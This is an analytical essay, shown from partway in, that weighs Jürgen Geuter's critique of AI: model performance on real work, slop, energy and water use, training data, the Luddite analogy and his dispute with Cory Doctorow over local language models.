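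Newer models followed within weeks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the key findings.

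Whether an average of 82% is useful depends on how long an employee would need to bring the model's draft up to standard. The employee might finish the remaining 18% quickly, or might have to redo the research to find what is missing. Epoch's test measures whether a model could replace the employee, but it doesn't measure that time.

Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking the same model to review its draft is a poor substitute for a human reader. Hong also found that the two leading models are 17 points apart on this work, although they roughly tie on Epoch's general index of capabilities. A company that chooses a model by its benchmark scores could therefore badly underestimate how much its staff will have to fix.

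### Critics who use the tools

Geuter asks whose real problem such a machine solves. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, Molly White describes some that it solves for her. White is a software developer and writer who, like Geuter, became known for criticising blockchains. She uses language models to find words she can't quite recall, proofread her newsletter and write short pieces of code. One model listed eight possible mistakes in a draft, of which she counts four as real catches and a fifth as a genuine error inside a quotation. The false alarms were little trouble because she could quickly see whether each suggestion was right. A script that a model wrote to convert a list of blogs from one file format to another worked the first time.

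The results of these tasks are easy to check. When White tried Copilot on a browser extension, it kept suggesting plausible code that did not work, and she switched it off. She also accepts Geuter's premise that everything a model writes must be checked carefully for errors that can be hard to spot, and she would not trust a model with anything important.

She disagrees with critics who dismiss the technology outright. She thinks this weakens their case, because readers who have benefited from the tools will notice that the criticism doesn't match their experience. Hackaday's article reached a similar view two years later. Its author, who had made fun of AI-written code three years before, now thinks that simply dismissing it is "no longer appropriate". But the article also predicts that relying too heavily on the tools will create far more work to fix the resulting problems.

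The objection only partly applies to Geuter, who accepts machine translation and a few other uses, mostly of specialised tools. When he turns to chatbots and coding assistants, he lists studies with bad results and none with good ones, and he overstates the Australian trial. A programmer who has just saved an afternoon with a coding assistant will not find that experience in his account. Geuter would persuade more of these programmers if he said which tasks take so long to check that the tools save no time.

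White also raises a doubt that measuring the time saved cannot settle. If one person has a model expand a few notes into a long email and the recipient has a model shorten it again, both save time on something neither needed, and it would be more sensible to send the notes. Geuter uses the same example, with the comment "brave new world".

### Slop

Slop is low-quality AI-generated content that people publish in bulk. Geuter describes it in the essay without using the word. He writes that AI-generated texts and images are increasingly flooding the web and that even people without special training reject them for their poor quality.

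Geuter cites a study by Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu as evidence of the rejection. They surveyed more than 1,000 adults in the United States. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a television that were identical except that one included the words "artificial intelligence". The group that read that version was less willing to buy the television, according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*. The effect appeared in all eight product and service categories and was stronger for risky purchases such as medical devices. Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that the researchers compared the term with "high tech", so a general dislike of technical jargon does not explain the effect.

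Geuter reports that people rated the same product as worse when they heard it contained AI. The researchers measured people's intention to buy the product and attributed the drop to lower emotional trust. Someone may distrust an AI television without thinking its picture is worse. More importantly, nobody in the study judged an AI-generated text or image. The study supports Geuter's remark that the label "AI" is becoming a stigma, but it is not evidence that readers can recognise slop or turn away from it.

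A Hackaday writer and a reader have different impressions of how the public responds to slop. The writer sees consumers developing a "hair-trigger response to slop". The reader replied that the writer is insulated and that the general public accepts and embraces slop, but granted that people reject it when someone forces it on them, for instance at work.

Geuter gives no figure for how much of the web is AI-generated. Such a figure would not measure how much of the web is slop. For example, a shopkeeper who uses a model to correct the English on a product page has published AI-generated text, and it may be better than the original. The figure also wouldn't measure how much AI-generated text people read, because search engines and platforms determine which pages they see. The AI-generated share is easier to estimate for code, because the tools often leave their name on a change. METR put the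 share of GitHub changes written by one such tool, Claude Code, at about 4% in early 2026.

White writes that slop is worst in e-book shops, online marketplaces, review sections and anywhere else that rewards large amounts of cheap text. She points out that website owners were stuffing pages with search terms and running content farms long before ChatGPT, and that the quantity and speed are what have changed. Slop is therefore a better example of a familiar harm becoming easier to cause than of a new harm.

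Producers of slop skip the checking Geuter describes and leave it to readers. With the figures from the clerk example, a publisher who skips the check saves the full 50 minutes. If 1,000 readers then each spend one minute finding out that the page is worthless, they lose almost 17 hours in total. Slop can therefore spread even where AI makes people as a whole less productive, because publishers save time even when their readers lose more.

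The same thing can happen inside an organisation. Another Hackaday reader described administrators who use language models to write project plans, then pass the plans on to staff. Some of the plans refer to things that don't exist. The staff ask what is meant, get a new plan a couple of days later, and have to read it from the beginning, sometimes several times before they can start work. This is one anonymous anecdote, but a survey of those administrators could well find that AI saves them time.

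## The costs he names, and whether to refuse the technology

In his PROKLA essay, Geuter lists the electricity, cooling water and specialised hardware that companies need to train and run AI models. He writes that a query to an AI system uses at least ten times as much energy as a comparable web search, and that a medium-length conversation with ChatGPT uses more than 500 ml of cooling water.

### Energy and water

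The tenfold figure comes from a commentary in the journal Joule, *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), and it started as a remark about money. In February 2023 the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that an exchange with a language model would likely cost ten times as much as a keyword search. De Vries applied this ratio to Google's own figure of 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) per search, which dates from 2009, and got about 3 Wh. He compared the result with other estimates:

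| Basis of the estimate | Wh per request | Multiple of a 0.3 Wh search |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in early 2023, from its estimated number of servers | at most 2.9 | 10 |
| The Alphabet chairman's remark about cost | about 3 | 10 |
| BLOOM, an open research model, from its recorded consumption | 3.96 | 13 |
| A chatbot built into every Google search (two estimates) | 6.9 to 8.9 | 23 to 30 |

Ten times was therefore a reasonable guess for early 2023. Geuter's "at least" is too firm, because the ChatGPT estimate is an upper limit and the search figure was 14 years old.

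A single query uses little energy on any of these estimates. Boiling a litre of water takes roughly as much energy as 30 queries at 3 Wh. All of ChatGPT's traffic in early 2023 would have used about 0.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or 0.1% of the 205 TWh that de Vries gives for the world's data centres. De Vries was more worried about growth. If Nvidia shipped 1.5 million AI servers in 2027, in line with one forecast, they could use 85 to 134 TWh a year at full capacity.

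Efficiency might offset some of that growth. Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption?* cites a study that found computing in data centres grew more than fivefold between 2010 and 2018 while their energy use rose 6%. De Vries doubts this will happen again, because cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it. He warns against extreme optimism and pessimism, but also advises developers to ask whether they need AI at all, which is close to Geuter's position.

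The estimates of energy use per query are out of date. Many newer models use only part of their network for each word. ACCU's *Letter to the Editor* extrapolates that running one of them, Kimi K2, should take under 8% of the power of the older Llama 3.1. In EWS Schönau's *Viele unterschätzen den Fußabdruck ihrer digitalen Gewohnheiten*, an interviewer for the German energy cooperative estimates that the energy for one video call would generate several hundred paragraphs of text. Both figures are estimates rather than measurements, but they suggest that a short answer now takes little energy.

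On the other hand, people now give models much longer tasks. Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens to find its 3-SAT algorithm, as much text as 28,000 answers of 500 tokens each. Total consumption is now more informative than consumption per query for comparing such uses. In May 2025, VU Amsterdam's *AI rapidly on its way to becoming the largest energy consumer* reported new research by de Vries, who now publishes as de Vries-Gao. According to the text of the article, AI will probably rank *among* the digital sector's biggest users of energy, a weaker claim than the headline's. The article also criticizes a lack of transparency, which makes any total hard to check.

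Geuter attributes the figure of half a litre of water per conversation to "scientific estimates" and gives no reference. The figure means little without the length of the conversation, since it is 50 ml per answer over ten answers and 10 ml over fifty. Readers would also need to know whether it includes the water that power stations use.

An average also doesn't show where a company takes its water. Brennan Kenneth Brown's blog post *An Open Letter to Cory Doctorow* (brennan.day) describes Amazon data centres in eastern Oregon cooled with water already polluted by fertiliser. As the water evaporates, the nitrates left behind become more concentrated. If that account is right, people nearby have a serious complaint even if the average conversation uses very little water.

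### AI as a reason to postpone climate measures

Geuter writes that AI's energy needs led Microsoft to give up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral by 2030. He cites a May 2024 Bloomberg article by Akshat Rathi and Dina Bass, but according to its headline, the company's AI push "imperils" the goal and emissions had jumped 30%. Geuter exaggerates, because a company can still meet a goal it has put at risk, and the public can still hold it to that goal. The 30% rise would have been enough to support his point.

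He then turns to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. By Geuter's account, Schmidt told a panel in October 2024 that AI's energy needs were practically unlimited, that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that it should bet on AI to solve the problem eventually. Geuter replies that people have known for decades that they need to rebuild the energy system and use less energy. He accepts that inventions such as electric cars can help, but objects that promising an unspecified future solution from AI gives people permission to do nothing now.

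Schmidt's conclusion, as Geuter reports it, doesn't follow even if the world will miss its climate goals. Climate damage grows with total emissions, so missing a target narrowly is better than missing it by a lot. And even if an AI system designed a much better battery next year, somebody would still have to build the factories, connect the batteries to the grid and close the coal plants. Those are the political decisions that betting on AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

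Geuter has less evidence that the promise of AI delays anything. The essay *Shells and peripherals* describes a similar habit, in which people come to see technology as the only effective route to social change and feel relieved of the hard work of governing. But a government can subsidise data centres and wind farms in the same budget. To show that the promise of AI causes delay, Geuter would need an example of officials citing AI when they dropped or postponed a climate measure, and he gives none.

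### What he means by calling himself a Luddite

In January 2026 Geuter gave a talk in Bremen on AI and work. The slides, *Die Ludditen hatten recht* ("The Luddites were right", 2026), are on the website of the Arbeitnehmerkammer, the chamber that represents employees in the state of Bremen. He argues that the Luddites had nothing against technology. English textile workers had organised much of their own work, improved their own tools and kept a large share of the gains. They turned on the machines when factory owners used them to destroy this way of life. Geuter quotes the writer Gavin Mueller, who says that calling this a fight against machines is like saying "a boxer fights against fists".

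Geuter says that Britain introduced the death penalty in 1812 for destroying power looms, but the law on his slide is the Destruction of Stocking Frames Act. This correction strengthens his point. Stocking frames were knitting machines that workers had used for generations, so people can hardly have destroyed them for being new.

Geuter makes the same argument about AI, saying that when employers cut jobs "because of AI", the belief that software can do the work is enough to weaken employees, whether or not it can. Employers can tell anyone who asks for a raise that AI would be cheaper. His example is Klarna, a payments company that had to hire many people again. He asks whether the new hires earn as much as their predecessors and feel secure in their jobs, but gives no answer.

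The same slides contain evidence against him. Geuter cites a study of 25,000 jobs that found chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or working hours in any occupation, ruling out effects larger than 1%. He uses it to show that AI has not delivered the promised productivity, but the study also suggests that AI had not yet pushed wages down on average. A threat could still frighten people without affecting their pay, but showing that would take a different study.

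His history also weakens his case for impatience. The power loom dates from the late 18th century, but he says it overtook manual work only from the middle of the 19th, after owners had reorganised production around it. By that standard, three years of disappointing figures on chatbots are weak evidence of their eventual effect. He could reply that the workers of 1812 didn't live to see the benefits, and that he is concerned with people who have jobs now.

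It is harder to tell whether Geuter objects to the machine or only to its use. On one slide he adopts researcher Ali Alkhatib's view that AI is an ideological project for moving power and autonomy away from individuals. He concludes that AI is a political artefact rather than a technical one with political consequences. If so, a better owner could not fix it. But if the Luddites were right to object only to how owners used machines, then a language model with a different owner might be acceptable. Geuter's dispute with Cory Doctorow is largely about this question.

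### Work taken for training

Geuter notes that the power loom contained centuries of knowledge about making textiles. Language models contain other people's work more directly. His PROKLA essay describes how companies collect practically everything they can find on the internet as training data. Bajohr, George and Paterno (2025) discuss what this means for literature in *Killt ChatGPT den Deutschaufsatz?*. Nina George is a bestselling novelist whose books became training material without anyone asking her. An essay in Prospect, by a writer whose online texts went into such models, explicitly makes the link to the Luddites and calls them "savvy labour activists".

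This objection combines two complaints. One is that companies used people's work without asking them, which would be just as true if the resulting model were free and nobody lost a job. The other is that companies use people's work to compete with them. Hong Minhee (2026), in *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world*, argues that the second complaint is strongest for image generators. A system that imitates a particular illustrator's style takes customers from that illustrator, while the effect of a language model is much harder to trace.

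Doctorow fears that if AI companies had to buy licences, the money would go to the media companies that own the rights, not to the people who made the work. That is a good reason to distrust licensing as a remedy, but it doesn't address George's complaint that nobody asked her.

### The dispute with Cory Doctorow

Doctorow is a Canadian novelist and technology activist who coined the word "enshittification" for the way online platforms get worse. On 19 February 2026 he described on his blog, Pluralistic, how he checks each post for typos. He runs a language model on his own laptop through a program called Ollama, with the instruction "find typos". It finds three or four a day, including wrong words that are correctly spelled, such as "of top of everything else". He estimates that about half of what it flags is false alarms, which he ignores.

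He expected complaints and answered them in advance. He called the refusal to use language models "purity culture", and said that anyone who rejects technology with immoral origins would have to give up silicon chips, because William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor, was a racist. He thinks people should take such technology from its owners and make free versions of it. He also said that collecting web pages for analysis is not unethical, and that search engines do the same thing.

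Geuter replied the next day in *Acting ethically in an imperfect world*. The post is closed to automated research tools, so this report relies on other people's replies that quote or summarize it. Hähnel quotes it at greatest length, in *A Critique Of A Critique (Of LLMs And Technology Critique In General)*. In those quotations, Geuter says that Doctorow attacks "a ridiculous made-up figure", and that critics mostly object to how companies produce these systems and how people use them. Hong Minhee's summary of the objections includes electricity and water use, training data taken without consent, bad treatment of data labelers in poorer countries, and damage to shared knowledge such as open-source software.

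Geuter and Doctorow disagree less about the typo checker than the tone suggests. Geuter grants that many of the criticisms probably don't apply very strongly to Doctorow's case, and that demanding perfect purity achieves nothing. He drafts a justification he would apparently accept, in which the user acknowledges the criticisms, chooses a small model with openly available weights and checks the results in detail. Doctorow already does the last two but doesn't acknowledge the criticisms, since he thinks most of them are wrong.

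According to Hong Minhee, Geuter also accused Doctorow of a double standard, because Doctorow refuses on principle to join the social network Bluesky. Hong Minhee thinks the criticism is fair, but Doctorow's post contains a defence. Doctorow objects to the terms that bind every user who opens an account with the company, and he plans to run his own Bluesky server. That is consistent with avoiding ChatGPT and running a model on a laptop.

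### Is using it wrong in itself?

Doctorow answered in March 2026 with *William Gibson vs Margaret Thatcher*, published on Pluralistic. He argues that people should judge a technology by what it does, not where it came from, because every technology has terrible people somewhere in its history. He quotes Geuter's objections that language models make products worse, make learning harder, and cause emissions, water use and electronic waste. Doctorow says none of this happens when he uses a model on his own computer to look for a missing full stop.

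This is a strong reply to people who think any contact with a language model is shameful, but it works less well against Geuter, whose quoted objections are mostly about present effects. brennan.day makes the same point, that people oppose generative AI for harms it is causing now. Buying a transistor today doesn't help Shockley, who is dead, whereas a chatbot subscription pays for its maker's next round of training.

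Geuter can't consistently hold that all use is wrong, either. He accepts machine translation, although it also depends on texts that other people wrote. Hong Minhee, whose first language is Korean, needed a language model to follow the nuances of Geuter's English post. Because the site appeared to feed garbage to AI scrapers, Hong had to copy the text by hand. Geuter had a coherent reason to block the scrapers, but blocking them made a use he approves of harder for a reader who needed it.

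Whether a use is wrong therefore depends on how much it adds to the harm and what it achieves. Someone could defend a typo checker and still condemn a slop farm that runs on the same model.

### Does running a model locally remove the objections?

Running a model locally removes some of the costs Geuter names. Doctorow wrote in Pluralistic's *Discernment* in July 2026 that his checker uses no more carbon than blurring a picture in an image editor, and that his network logs show it sends no data to anyone. Running it locally also leaves him less dependent on the large American companies that worry Geuter.

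However, the energy argument has little to do with the model being local. A laptop drawing 60 watts for three minutes uses 3 Wh, the same as de Vries's estimate for a ChatGPT query. Doctorow's use is harmless to the climate because it is small, and an equally small use of a commercial chatbot would be nearly as harmless.

Doctorow also counts only the electricity for running the model, not for training it. BLOOM's training took 433 megawatt-hours, according to de Vries. If people sent such a model 100 million requests in its lifetime, each request's share of the training would be 4.3 Wh, more than BLOOM used to answer it. With ten billion requests, the share would be negligible. Doctorow can fairly say that the company had already spent this energy and that his typos did not cause it. Geuter's side can answer that developers release free models because they expect people to use them.

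The objection about training data still applies in full. In a discussion titled *You know you can just not use AI, right?*, Matt Campbell points out that the software for running local models is open source, but the models' training data is usually proprietary, so users can't find out whose work went into them. Doctorow's comparison with search engines doesn't settle this, because a search engine sends readers to the author and a language model usually doesn't. That difference hardly matters for a typo checker, since nobody reads its output instead of the writing it was trained on, but it matters a great deal for a chatbot that summarises articles.

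Hähnel objects on practical grounds that most people use the big companies' models rather than one on their laptop. A defence of Doctorow's checker therefore covers only a small part of what people do with AI.

### Does refusal change anything?

Hong Minhee wants workers and the public to reclaim language models, an argument borrowed from Karl Marx, who wrote that workers needed time to distinguish between machinery and "its employment by capital", and to direct their attacks at the second. Geuter, in his slides, credits the Luddites with making this distinction from the start. In the earlier essay *Histomat of F/OSS*, Hong Minhee welcomed the use of free software for training and objected only to companies' exclusive ownership of the resulting models. By Hong Minhee's account, Geuter thinks reclaiming the models is unrealistic because building a rival to the leading ones would cost billions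 and do the same environmental damage. Hong Minhee answers that there are other routes, including licences, laws that force companies to release their models, and publicly funded models.

These routes would change who profits, and they deserve more attention than Geuter seems to give them. But a publicly owned model would still need electricity, and programmers who are happy to share their code can't consent on behalf of novelists. Hong Minhee admits to describing a direction rather than a programme.

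Hähnel expects little from either reclaiming or criticism. People have mortgages and children, he writes, and few will risk their jobs over the ethics of a coding assistant. He suggests smaller steps, such as persuading an employer to save money by using fewer tokens, which also saves energy. This is sensible advice as long as tokens are expensive, but if prices fall, the employer loses that reason to economise.

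In *What is AI criticism for?*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan, who was not replying to Geuter, imagines that all academics had rejected language models from the start. He concludes that it would have made little difference, because students did not wait for their lecturers' approval. He compares this to social media, which people criticise fluently and continue to use. He wants critics to help people decide when and how to use these systems, and when to avoid them. Carrigan cut the passage from a book and isn't sure he still agrees with it. He gives no data, but the comparison with social media is persuasive.

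But it shows the weakness of disapproval more than the weakness of refusal. Academics can't control whether students open a chatbot, whereas screenwriters can withhold scripts from studios, and *Programming Isn’t Special* recalls that writers went on strike to get protections against AI. The Luddites also acted together. They lost, but Geuter thinks it may be time to try again. Doctorow's criticism of people who "shop very carefully" doesn't apply to this kind of refusal, because Geuter models it on a labour dispute.

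Refusal can also be worthwhile without a movement. If a ministry declines to buy a chatbot that would not have helped any nurse, it saves the money even if every other ministry buys one.
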